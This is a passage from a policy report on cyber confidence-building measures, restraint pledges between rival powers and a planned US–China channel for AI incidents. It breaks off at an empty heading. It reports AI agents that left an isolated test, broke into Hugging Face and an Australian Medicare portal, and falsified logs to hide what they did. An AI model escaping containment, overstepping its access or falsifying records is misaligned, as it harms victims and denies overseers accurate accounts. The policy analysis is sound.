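The OAS focuses on training, and more than 850 officials have taken its courses since 2017. Its members stress that a query is not an accusation, since many attacks start in or pass through a third country, though it does signal that the sender sees a possible threat to its national security.

Two other organisations have adopted cyber CBMs. In 2024 ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, adopted three through a directive that makes their aims legally binding, and all twelve members soon named contacts. CICA, a forum of 28 Asian states, agreed on five in 2021 at the initiative of China and Russia. The CICA measures are mostly general commitments and have so far led to workshops.

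### Use in real incidents

Governments have described a few occasions when they used their contact points. Kazakhstan asked another state for information through the OSCE's network during a cyber incident. The Czech Republic used the network during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn other states of attacks on hospitals. Germany has reported major incidents through it since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for towns in North Rhine-Westphalia. States in the Americas used their contact points in 2022 during a large ransomware campaign by the criminal group Conti.

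These accounts come mostly from governments that promote CBMs at the UN, and the OSCE's secretariat does not track how states use its directory. They show that officials can pass on warnings and ask for information. None describes a government that suspected a rival of an attack, asked it through a contact point and changed its mind because of the answer. Such a case would be the best evidence that CBMs prevent escalation. One may have occurred without becoming public, since the participants would normally keep the exchange confidential.

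Other measures have mostly not been carried out. The directory is the only one of the UN's eight CBMs that states have done much specifically to implement. By late 2025 they had taken no concrete steps on the critical infrastructure measure beyond exchanging information in meetings. OAS members agreed in 2022 to develop scales for the severity of incidents but had not begun, and the infrastructure operators who were supposed to meet regularly under the Asian forum never did. Pleil finds that progress is easiest to see where a measure requires something definite, such as the name of an official. The best-documented successes are therefore also the least demanding, since a government gives up very little by supplying a telephone number.

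### The US–Russian hotline of 2013

The best-documented test between rivals took place outside these organisations, when the United States and Russia agreed in June 2013 on three channels for communicating about cyber incidents. Their emergency response teams would exchange technical information. Their nuclear risk reduction centres, which already passed notices of missile launches, would also handle urgent questions about cyber incidents. A telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The two governments also set up a working group on further measures. This cooperation broke down after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014, but the link between the nuclear centres survived.

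In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from US Democratic Party organisations and released them under false identities, including that of a lone Romanian hacker. The US government publicly accused Russia on 7 October. On 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration sent a message through the nuclear centres. According to Borghard and Lonergan, the administration used it to tell President Putin that the laws of armed conflict applied to cyberspace. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but did not reply until after the vote, when it denied the accusation.

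Borghard and Lonergan regard the effect of the message as uncertain. In February 2018 a US homeland security official, Jeanette Manfra, disclosed that Russian hackers had got into a small number of state election systems, but it is not known whether this happened before or after the message. American officials had also feared sabotage on election day, but none came to light. The message may have helped prevent it, or Russia may never have planned it.

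The hotline delivered the message to the right office despite two years of hostility over Ukraine, and the Russians acknowledged it within a day. But Washington was warning a government it had already accused of a deliberate operation, so a denial was the obvious reply. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the line would perform in the case it was built for, when one side has misread the other and both want to avoid a conflict. It does show how long a government can put off a substantive answer when delay suits it.

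### Whether CBMs need trust

Some evidence supports the objection that CBMs work only between states that already trust each other. The US–Russian working group collapsed when relations did, and political tensions have blocked much of the Asian forum's programme. The clearest examples of states using the OSCE's network are warnings that no recipient had reason to resent.

Governments designed CBMs for enemies. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963 because they feared each other, while friendly governments have less need for a special procedure to ask each other questions. Distrust can also increase the use of CBMs. In 2022, Germany began to share more through the OSCE, citing heightened geopolitical tensions. This shows that a threat from Russia gave Germany a reason to inform other states, but not whether the OSCE network improved anything between Germany and Russia.

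Both positions are partly right because they concern different kinds of trust. A government can use a contact line without believing that its rival is honest or well-meaning, as long as it believes the rival also wants to avoid an accidental war. In 2016 Russia was interfering in the US election on purpose, so a shared fear of accidental war gave it no reason to stop. During a crisis over Taiwan, by contrast, Beijing might badly want Washington to know that it had not ordered anyone to use its access to American power companies. The line would let Beijing say so, although Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it.

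A rival could also use CBMs to deceive. During the Cold War, some officials and scholars feared that an enemy would hide a surprise attack behind them. Borghard and Lonergan write that governments eased this fear by being more open than required, and that regular practice makes departures from a state's usual behaviour easier to notice. Both remedies are weaker for cyber operations. A state can invite observers to watch its tanks, but it cannot show them an attack tool without making the tool useless. Usual behaviour is also hard to establish in the UN directory because so many contacts miss a routine test. The OSCE's more reliable contacts offer a better baseline.

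If B describes the attack on its port in as much detail as possible, A learns what B's engineers have found and, by omission, what they have missed. If A's military sent the agent, A's operators could use the description to hide the rest of their access. B can limit this risk by sharing only what it needs to get an answer, but a vague question is easier for A to evade. Governments may therefore hesitate to use the directory when a rival is the main suspect.

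### What the measures lack for AI agents

The UN's and the OSCE's measures do not mention AI. This matters little when a state sends an AI agent on purpose, because the victim can report the intrusion like any other. The measures fit less well when an agent leaves a laboratory test and enters foreign systems without orders. The OSCE's forms differ by what the sender wants, such as information or a consultation. National severity scales, which 35 OSCE states have or are developing, rank incidents by harm. Neither the forms nor the scales give a government a recognised way to declare that the intruder was a company's AI agent and that nobody told it to attack.

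The procedures also leave it to the victim to make first contact. A company may discover that its agent has escaped before the owner of the foreign system notices anything, and the company's government could then warn the other side first. Such a warning would be more convincing than a denial made after an accusation, because a state hiding a deliberate attack would have little reason to draw attention to it. Officials are already free to give such a warning, but the UN's procedure covers only questions and answers, and they may worry that they are admitting legal responsibility. States could agree that an early warning is not an admission of fault, much as OAS members agree that a query is not an accusation.

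Technical contacts may not know whom to ask about an AI model, because they usually come from emergency response teams, which deal with networks under attack and may have no link to the companies that build or test such models. The OAS tells its contacts to gather information from companies where necessary, and it suggests that governments set up a standing group of officials so that the contact knows whom to approach. For AI agents, such a group would need a contact at each large developer with the authority to shut an agent down.

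Response times are the most obvious mismatch. The UN's tests give a contact 48 hours to confirm receipt of a message, which is as long as the port in the example stayed closed. An AI agent can take data within minutes, as one of the ARTEX cases showed. An explanation on the third day could still arrive before any retaliation, because governments have usually taken weeks or longer to decide how to respond to a cyberattack, but it cannot stop an agent that is still at work. To stop one, each side would need technical staff on duty day and night who could cut off a server without waiting for diplomats to agree on a reply.

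New measures on these points will be hard to agree on. The OSCE stopped adding to its list in 2017, and OAS members and most UN members also want to carry out existing measures rather than add more. When Iran proposed a ninth UN measure, on access to ICT markets, Western states opposed it, partly because they thought it would help sanctioned countries obtain technology. Adapting existing measures would be easier. The UN's query form is still a draft, so states could add a question about whether an AI agent carried out the intrusion and whether anyone had ordered it. In September 2026, the United States and China instead agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, but that would not help a third country whose port had closed.

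## Promises of restraint between rival powers

A contact line lets rivals talk about an intrusion but leaves them free to carry one out. A few governments have gone further and promised not to do certain things in a rival's networks. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal each other's commercial secrets, and China and Russia made a broader promise not to attack each other's systems. In 2021 the United States tried to get Russia to spare sixteen kinds of infrastructure. None of these arrangements provided for inspection. The best evidence concerns the US–China pledge, because a security company had records of break-ins from before and after it.

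### The threat that produced the 2015 pledge

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 President Obama gave himself the power to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profit from their thefts. At the end of that August the Washington Post reported that his administration was preparing to use this power against Chinese companies and individuals but had not yet decided whether to do so. Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, criticised the administration for deliberating in public.

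The threat had more effect than that criticism implied, because President Xi was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit, which sanctions would have overshadowed. Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records that on 16 September Obama was still calling the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop". But by then officials from both sides had reached substantial agreement in an all-night meeting, and Fortune (2015) reported that Washington had put the sanctions on hold without ruling them out.

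### What the two presidents promised

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) gives the text of the 25 September commitment between the United States and China. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business data, to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same promise in the same words, so neither side could later claim to have agreed to something else. The commitment was political and had no legal force.

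The promise covers only thefts that a government carries out or knowingly supports. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. The promise is also limited to thefts intended to help companies compete. A spy who copies the design of a guidance system breaks it if the copy is for a Chinese manufacturer but not if it is for China's air force, and the victim would see the same break-in in either case. Segal and Laskai point out that hackers could therefore keep attacking defence contractors and makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, and claim national security as the motive.

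Both governments left ordinary espionage out of the pledge. Earlier in 2015, US officials had discovered that intruders had copied the records of more than 20 million people from the federal personnel office, and they traced the theft to China. The pledge would not have forbidden that theft. This omission suited the United States, which also spies on foreign governments and said it did not steal for its companies. The United States therefore gave up nothing, by its own account, while China gave up a useful practice and got a state visit without sanctions.

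The presidents also agreed that each side would give timely answers when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of these answers, and officials could use a new hotline if a request stalled. The ministers met in December 2015 and in June and December 2016. The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reports that officials had run a tabletop exercise in April 2016 and planned to test the hotline before September. Under President Trump, a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity replaced these meetings. At the dialogue's first meeting, in October 2017, both sides said everything agreed since 2015 remained valid, according to Federal Times' *Trump admin, China reaffirm commitment to 2015 cyber agreement* (2017).

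The meetings gave the United States a place to complain, but no neutral body judged whether its complaints were right. In December 2015 the Washington Post reported that China had arrested hackers it blamed for the theft from the personnel office. Beijing called the theft an ordinary crime, and outsiders could not check whether it had arrested the right people.

At his press conference with Xi Jinping, Obama said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions", and he kept sanctions as an option (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

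### FireEye's count of intrusions

Nine months later, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The data came from FireEye's investigations at hacked organisations, the client networks it monitored and its detection products. FireEye counted a compromise whenever a group got into a victim's network from outside. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them in American networks and 80 in networks across 25 other countries.

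FireEye also found that the number of compromises active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

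The intrusions continued, and between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye saw no data leave. Another group collected files on navigational software at an American technology company, apparently to take them. Such software has civilian and military uses, so FireEye could not tell whether such a theft was commercial without knowing who used the data afterwards.

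FireEye could see only part of what Chinese groups did. A group would drop out of the count if it moved to victims without FireEye's products or learned to avoid those products. But FireEye sells protection against Chinese hackers and has little commercial reason to announce that they have become less active, which makes the finding easier to believe.

The pledge cannot explain a decline that began before it, though it may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. The reorganisation of China's military is a more plausible cause. Since 2012 Xi had been bringing scattered cyber units under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which probably included hacking on the side. But he did not create the new force that absorbed those units until 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the decline began. American pressure fits the dates more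 closely, because prosecutors charged the five officers in May 2014, the month after the April count.

Greater stealth is the hardest explanation to test. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned all along to move commercial spying from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. Detected thefts would then have fallen more than actual thefts. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that the company still saw break-ins but no longer saw data theft on the earlier scale. An observer would see the same pattern whether the hackers had mostly stopped stealing data or had become better at hiding what they took.

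FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure, and treated the pledge as one event among many. Nobody can separate these causes by studying one decline in one country. Most plausibly, American pressure and Xi's reforms had already reduced the hacking, and the pledge was a further result of that pressure.

### The return of commercial theft

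By 2018 several security companies were reporting new Chinese attacks on American firms. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement, as Bing reports in *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. Joyce conceded that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and that the case was not clear-cut, but said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. China's foreign ministry replied that the accusation had no basis in fact. In December the United States charged two men it accused of working with the Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies around the world.

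Segal and Laskai think Beijing may only ever have wanted to stop getting caught, in which case thefts should have continued through 2015. One case suggests they did. In 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec, and dated one of the thefts, from the navigation company Trimble, to the months just after the pledge. However, the indictment did not accuse the Chinese government. Segal and Laskai's other explanation is that Beijing kept the promise while it was useful and dropped it as relations soured over trade and technology. The timing supports this, since C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes Joyce as saying that China's behaviour had worsened "over the past year". Both explanations could be true if some Chinese agencies took the pledge more seriously than others.

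Washington responded to the new thefts with criminal charges rather than the sanctions it had threatened in 2015. It imposed tariffs in 2018, partly over stolen technology, but these were a response to so many grievances that Beijing could not expect to escape them by restraining its hackers.

### Biden's list of sixteen sectors

In May 2021 a criminal gang attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which makes a victim's files unreadable until the victim pays. The company, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast, responded by shutting its pipeline for five days. A few weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked the meat company JBS. American officials believed that both gangs worked from Russia, whose police usually left such groups alone if they attacked only foreigners.

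On 16 June 2021, President Biden met President Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of the sixteen sectors that US policy defines as critical infrastructure, from energy and water to food and commercial buildings. Biden said these sectors should be off limits to any attack and that the United States would respond in kind if Russia violated these norms. Putin agreed to expert talks on cybersecurity but did not publicly accept the list, and he said that most cyberattacks came from the United States. The list was more specific than the UN norm on critical infrastructure, which leaves each state to decide what is critical, but it covered so much of the economy that almost any serious attack would hit something on it.

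On 2 July REvil attacked through software from the company Kaseya and reached up to 1,500 businesses. Biden telephoned Putin a week later and said afterwards that he expected Russia to act against criminals on its soil once it had enough information, even if the state had not sponsored them. REvil's websites went offline within days, for reasons nobody has established, and came back in September. That month another Russian-speaking gang, BlackMatter, attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. The cooperative told the gang that food was critical infrastructure, and the gang replied that the cooperative did not qualify. At about the same time, a senior FBI official said he saw no sign of Russian action against the gangs.

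The expert talks continued, and the Americans handed over names. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members of REvil at the request of the United States. A US official said that one of the men arrested was behind the Colonial attack. The arrests showed that Moscow could find the hackers when it wanted to. At the time, more than 100,000 Russian troops stood near Ukraine, and on the day of the announcement Ukraine was dealing with a cyberattack on dozens of government websites. The arrests may have been a reward for the talks, or a reminder of what the West stood to lose by opposing Russia over Ukraine.

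Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel. Russian courts later convicted eight of the suspects of crimes involving stolen payment data and malicious software. The last four, sentenced in 2025, went free because they had already served their time. The talks might have led to more arrests without the invasion, but in seven months they produced one large raid and no agreed list.

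### Russia and China

Russia and China signed an agreement on information security in Moscow in May 2015, and unlike the US–China pledge, it is legally binding. Each government agreed not to use the other's information resources unlawfully or interfere with them without permission, including through computer attacks. Newspapers called it a non-aggression pact for cyberspace. The agreement contains no exception for espionage, no means of checking compliance and no penalty for violations. It also treats any information that could harm a country's political system or its "spiritual" and cultural life as a threat, which reflects the idea of information security that Russia promotes at the UN.

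The evidence suggests that Chinese groups kept spying on Russia after the signing. In mid to late 2015, FireEye saw suspected Chinese groups send deceptive emails to an engineering company in Russia's energy sector and to what were probably Russian defence organisations. It did not say that any succeeded, and some may have come before the signing. In 2016 the Russian security company Kaspersky told Bloomberg that it had counted 194 Chinese intrusions into Russian industries in seven months, compared with 72 in all of 2015. In 2022 the Israeli company Check Point attributed a campaign against Russian defence research institutes to Chinese state hackers. In 2025 The New York Times reported on an internal FSB document that described China as an intelligence threat.

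These accounts come from companies and journalists. Moscow has not publicly accused Beijing of breaking the agreement, and it has good reasons not to, because it has relied heavily on Chinese trade since 2022. Less is known about Russian spying on China. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement has prevented any destructive attacks, because there is no sign that either government was planning one.

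### Why some promises held longer than others

The US–China pledge was narrow enough for both sides to make, since each could keep doing the spying it valued most. But whether a theft broke the pledge depended on the thief's motive, which investigators rarely learn. The agreement between Russia and China avoided this problem by forbidding nearly every kind of intrusion, including spying that neither government was likely to give up. Biden's list had the clearest test, because anyone can see whether a pipeline or a hospital has stopped working. But Biden was asking Russia to control criminals, so each new attack could mean that Moscow had approved it, ignored it or failed to prevent it.

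Detecting a broken promise did little to deter further breaches unless the other side faced a credible penalty that it could avoid by complying. In September 2015, Beijing knew what penalty Washington was preparing and what it had to promise to avoid it. By 2018, China faced US tariffs regardless of what its hackers did. After February 2022, Western sanctions on Russia were already so heavy that the threat of more over ransomware was a weak deterrent.

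Relations outside cyberspace mattered in both American cases, but a promise can hold between governments that are on bad terms. The US–China pledge worked best while the two governments were quarrelling over the South China Sea, whereas China apparently spied on Russia even as the two drew closer. Washington's leverage in 2015 came from an upcoming visit and a trade relationship that Beijing wanted to protect. A promise of this kind seems to last as long as the other side would lose something specific by breaking it. Three cases are too few to prove that, but none suggests that a promise can hold on its wording alone.

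### A promise about AI-enabled attacks

Suppose the United States and China promised not to use AI agents against each other's power grids. Judging whether either had broken the promise would require establishing the attacker's method, which is about as hard as establishing motive. Investigators can recognise a tool like ARTEX today, but later tools may be harder to recognise, and a government could claim it had complied because an officer approved each step. A promise not to attack the grids with any tool would be easier to judge and would protect the same people.

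Like the UN norm on critical infrastructure, a promise of restraint would still let each side keep access to the other's networks for later use unless the text also banned that. With such a ban, defenders could detect a violation in peacetime, but both governments would have to give up the kind of access that Washington says Volt Typhoon holds.

AI also makes it harder to tell who broke a promise. FireEye linked intrusions to particular groups partly by the groups' distinctive tools and habits, and that evidence is weaker when many groups share a tool such as ARTEX. Anthropic could describe the campaign it disclosed in 2025 because the attackers used its own model. If they had used an open-weight model, Anthropic would have had no record of how they used it.

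It would also be hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise credible. Washington has already sanctioned several Chinese companies over hacking, including one that it tied to Salt Typhoon. But in December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had shelved plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over that campaign, in order to protect a trade truce. Beijing had made its 2015 promise to save a summit, but by that account Washington was now the one making a concession to protect the relationship. A threat of sanctions over AI-enabled attacks would therefore carry less weight unless the damage was severe.

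A promise about agents that nobody ordered to attack has better prospects. The 2015 wording would not cover them, because a government does not "knowingly support" an intrusion it has never heard of. Biden's standard after the Kaseya attack fits them better, because it requires a government to act once it has enough information, whoever is to blame. A government can stop an AI laboratory far more easily than Russia could round up a criminal gang, because the laboratory has an address and managers who must obey the law. The government also has little reason to protect an agent that does not serve its purposes, and the other side could see whether the intrusion ended. However, the government would have to act far sooner than Russia, which took six months to make arrests after Kaseya.

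## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that it could become the first US–China mechanism made specifically for AI crises. It could also fill the gap that ordinary contact points leave when an AI agent enters foreign systems without orders. But each government has published only one sentence about the channel, and almost everything needed to make it work has been left to later talks.

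### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had arranged them at a summit in California the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round while Biden was in office.

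The idea of a US–China channel on AI came up again in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, they discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times.

On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports that, according to people close to the Chinese negotiators, time had been very short and the two sides had left specific questions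 for November. The article comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, so it is a fair guide to what Beijing wants people to hear.

Diplomats and security officials conducted the Geneva talks. Economic officials run the new dialogue, and preparations for it take place through the two countries' trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. This gives the AI talks a regular place in the calendar, which the Geneva talks never had, but it also exposes them to trade disputes. The two sides have tried to limit that risk by keeping American chip controls off the agenda.

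### One agreement in two texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit closed, said that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its account of the results late that night, and China published its own the next day. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American account, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

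| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | To be set up, for "SI incidents" | To be set up, for "AI incidents" |

In both texts, the channel is still to be built. Neither defines an incident, names the offices at each end or sets a time for giving notice. Both also omit the condition Bessent mentioned five days earlier, a threat to national security. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

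The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly presentational, because "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. It could matter if officials draw up a joint list of incidents. "Super intelligence" suggests only the most advanced systems, so the list might leave out break-ins by fairly ordinary agents, which can get into badly defended networks.

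According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officers could use a crisis line to ask about a suspected attack. The line would be less useful after an accident at an AI company, because officers would have to find out what had happened from civilians.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected that in the next round the two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

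Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they were, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent reported an understanding that people must stay involved in military decisions. No decision about the channel has been made public.

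It is less clear whether the officials held their own November exchange. The Korea Times had read the American text as referring to the Shenzhen summit, but five days after that summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue for November. United Daily News had dated it to 27 November, but no meeting that day has been confirmed. Until one of the governments publishes an account, the channel is best regarded as a plan that both presidents have endorsed rather than a working line of communication.

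### The incidents that gave the channel its purpose

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of their cyber skills and were supposed to be isolated from the internet. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. They also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by Voice of America.

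Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Both companies were in friendly countries and could resolve the matter between themselves.

News of an earlier intrusion took much longer to reach the victim. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a government data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Part of that delay came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion, and a notification rule could shorten only the part that came after. Australia is a close American ally with many ways of getting answers from Washington. A rival that discovered such an intrusion itself would have had up to 84 days to conclude that American spies were behind it.

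Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary reposted from a Chinese social-media account, argues that a different incident led to the channel. It cites a CNN story of 18 September, based on four unnamed sources. According to that story, an analyst in US special operations used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon would not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter.

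The commentary's evidence for a link is that Bessent made his proposal two days after CNN published the story. This is weak evidence, because neither government has connected the two events and the presidents had already discussed a dialogue in May. The story is still a useful test for any definition of an AI incident, because an AI system's mistake nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship even though no AI agent broke into anything.

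### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose a company in California is testing an agent on a Friday evening, which is Saturday morning in China. The agent leaves the test and enters the network of a large hospital in Chengdu. It copies some patient records, and then the server that schedules operations stops working, all without anyone having ordered it.

Either the company or the hospital might notice first, but the Hugging Face case suggests it could well be the hospital. Its engineers would find traffic from rented servers abroad, and Chinese officials, who already accuse the NSA of breaking into the national time centre, would readily suspect the agency again. The two governments have no agreement on detecting such incidents. They could each require companies to record what their AI agents do and to keep those records where the agents cannot alter them. Otherwise, agents could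 falsify their logs and the company might unknowingly send Beijing a false account.

Once the company knows, it has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly meets this need. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it counts a loss of control as such an incident only if somebody has died or been hurt, so the theft of patient records alone would probably not qualify. The law also does not provide for sharing the information with Beijing.

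The hospital would be under more pressure to report, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators at most a few hours to tell the authorities about a serious cyber incident. Beijing could therefore know about the break-in on Saturday, while Washington might not learn where it came from for two weeks. An American warning that arrived after a Chinese accusation would look like an excuse, so the channel's value may depend more on the reporting deadline for American companies than on anything the two governments write about the channel.

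The next decision is whether the incident is serious enough for a notice. The two governments have not agreed on a threshold, and analysts disagree about where it should be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent's September proposal referred to threats to national security.

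| Proposed trigger | Agent copies patient records | Agent halts operations at the hospital | False report about the cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably no notice | Notice | No notice, since nobody boarded the ship |
| Threat to national security (Bessent) | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges | Arguably notice |

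Chan's threshold is the easiest to apply, but it often comes too late. The hospital could have prevented the shutdown if it had known about the agent an hour earlier. Triolo's would produce earlier warnings, but many more of them. AI agents may enter thousands of poorly protected websites without doing harm, and European officials have already complained about the volume of requests they receive from other states. A compromise would require notice of any unauthorised entry into a short list of places, such as hospitals, utilities and government networks, even if the agent did no damage.

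A national-security test is problematic because one side has to apply it to the other's security. Huxiu identifies the main unresolved dispute as who decides that a threat is serious, and whether one country can set the threshold alone. According to Huxiu, China insists on reciprocity. This position is reasonable, because an American official cannot know how much a hospital in Chengdu matters to the Chinese army and has a strong incentive to decide that an embarrassing incident was minor. If the victim could also open the channel by asking a question, the sender's judgement would matter less.

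Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides first to define what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It argues that without reports nobody can build up a record of cases and learn from it how the risks develop. The proposal is more demanding than anything American officials have described in public, particularly in setting consequences for failing to report.

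According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. That wording works for the Chengdu case but would point to the wrong country in others. If the California company had been running a Chinese open-weight model, the warning would have been China's to send, although nobody in China could have known about the incident. It would make more sense to give the duty to warn to the country where the company running the agent is based.

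The first message should help the hospital and tell Beijing what kind of event this is. It would need to identify the hospital, the addresses the agent came from, when it entered, whether it was still active and what it had taken. It would also have to say that nobody had ordered the intrusion. It could leave out how the agent got in, at least until the hospital had fixed the vulnerability. Sun says that agreed contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when the danger of miscalculation is greatest.

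Both governments need staff to write and receive these messages. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could sit in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. EconoTimes notes that public statements do not name the offices involved, and Huxiu adds that China had not clearly said who would be responsible for the line. Bessent and He Lifeng can lead a dialogue, but neither the Treasury nor a vice-premier's office is an obvious place to handle technical evidence, such as a hospital's server logs, outside working hours.

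Beijing must then be sure that the message came from the US government. The two sides have published nothing about authentication. Washington and Moscow addressed this problem in 1963 by making their hotline a text link, and each side delivered the keys for its coded messages through its embassy. A modern equivalent is the digital signature. Each government keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public key in advance, preferably in person. The sender's software uses the secret key and the text to produce a signature, which the recipient checks with the public key. The check fails if even one character has been changed. Signatures would also protect against an AI system that imitates an official's voice or writing.

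A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. To show that it is true, Washington could include details the hospital can check against its own records, especially ones it has not yet found. It could also send a digital fingerprint of the company's logs, a short code calculated from the whole file. If the company later handed over the logs, Chinese experts could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had edited the logs since the warning. They would still have to trust that the logs were complete and accurate when the company made the fingerprint.

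The last step is the reply, for which there is also no public procedure. China's technicians could confirm receipt within an hour, say whether the hospital had shut the agent out and ask the company to preserve its records. China's political leaders could take longer to decide whether they believed the explanation. Separating the two replies would let technicians from both countries work together before Beijing accepted that the incident was an accident. Melanie Sisson of Brookings makes an exception for incidents that affect nuclear command or something equally critical. She told VOA that news of these should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

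### Reasons for doubt

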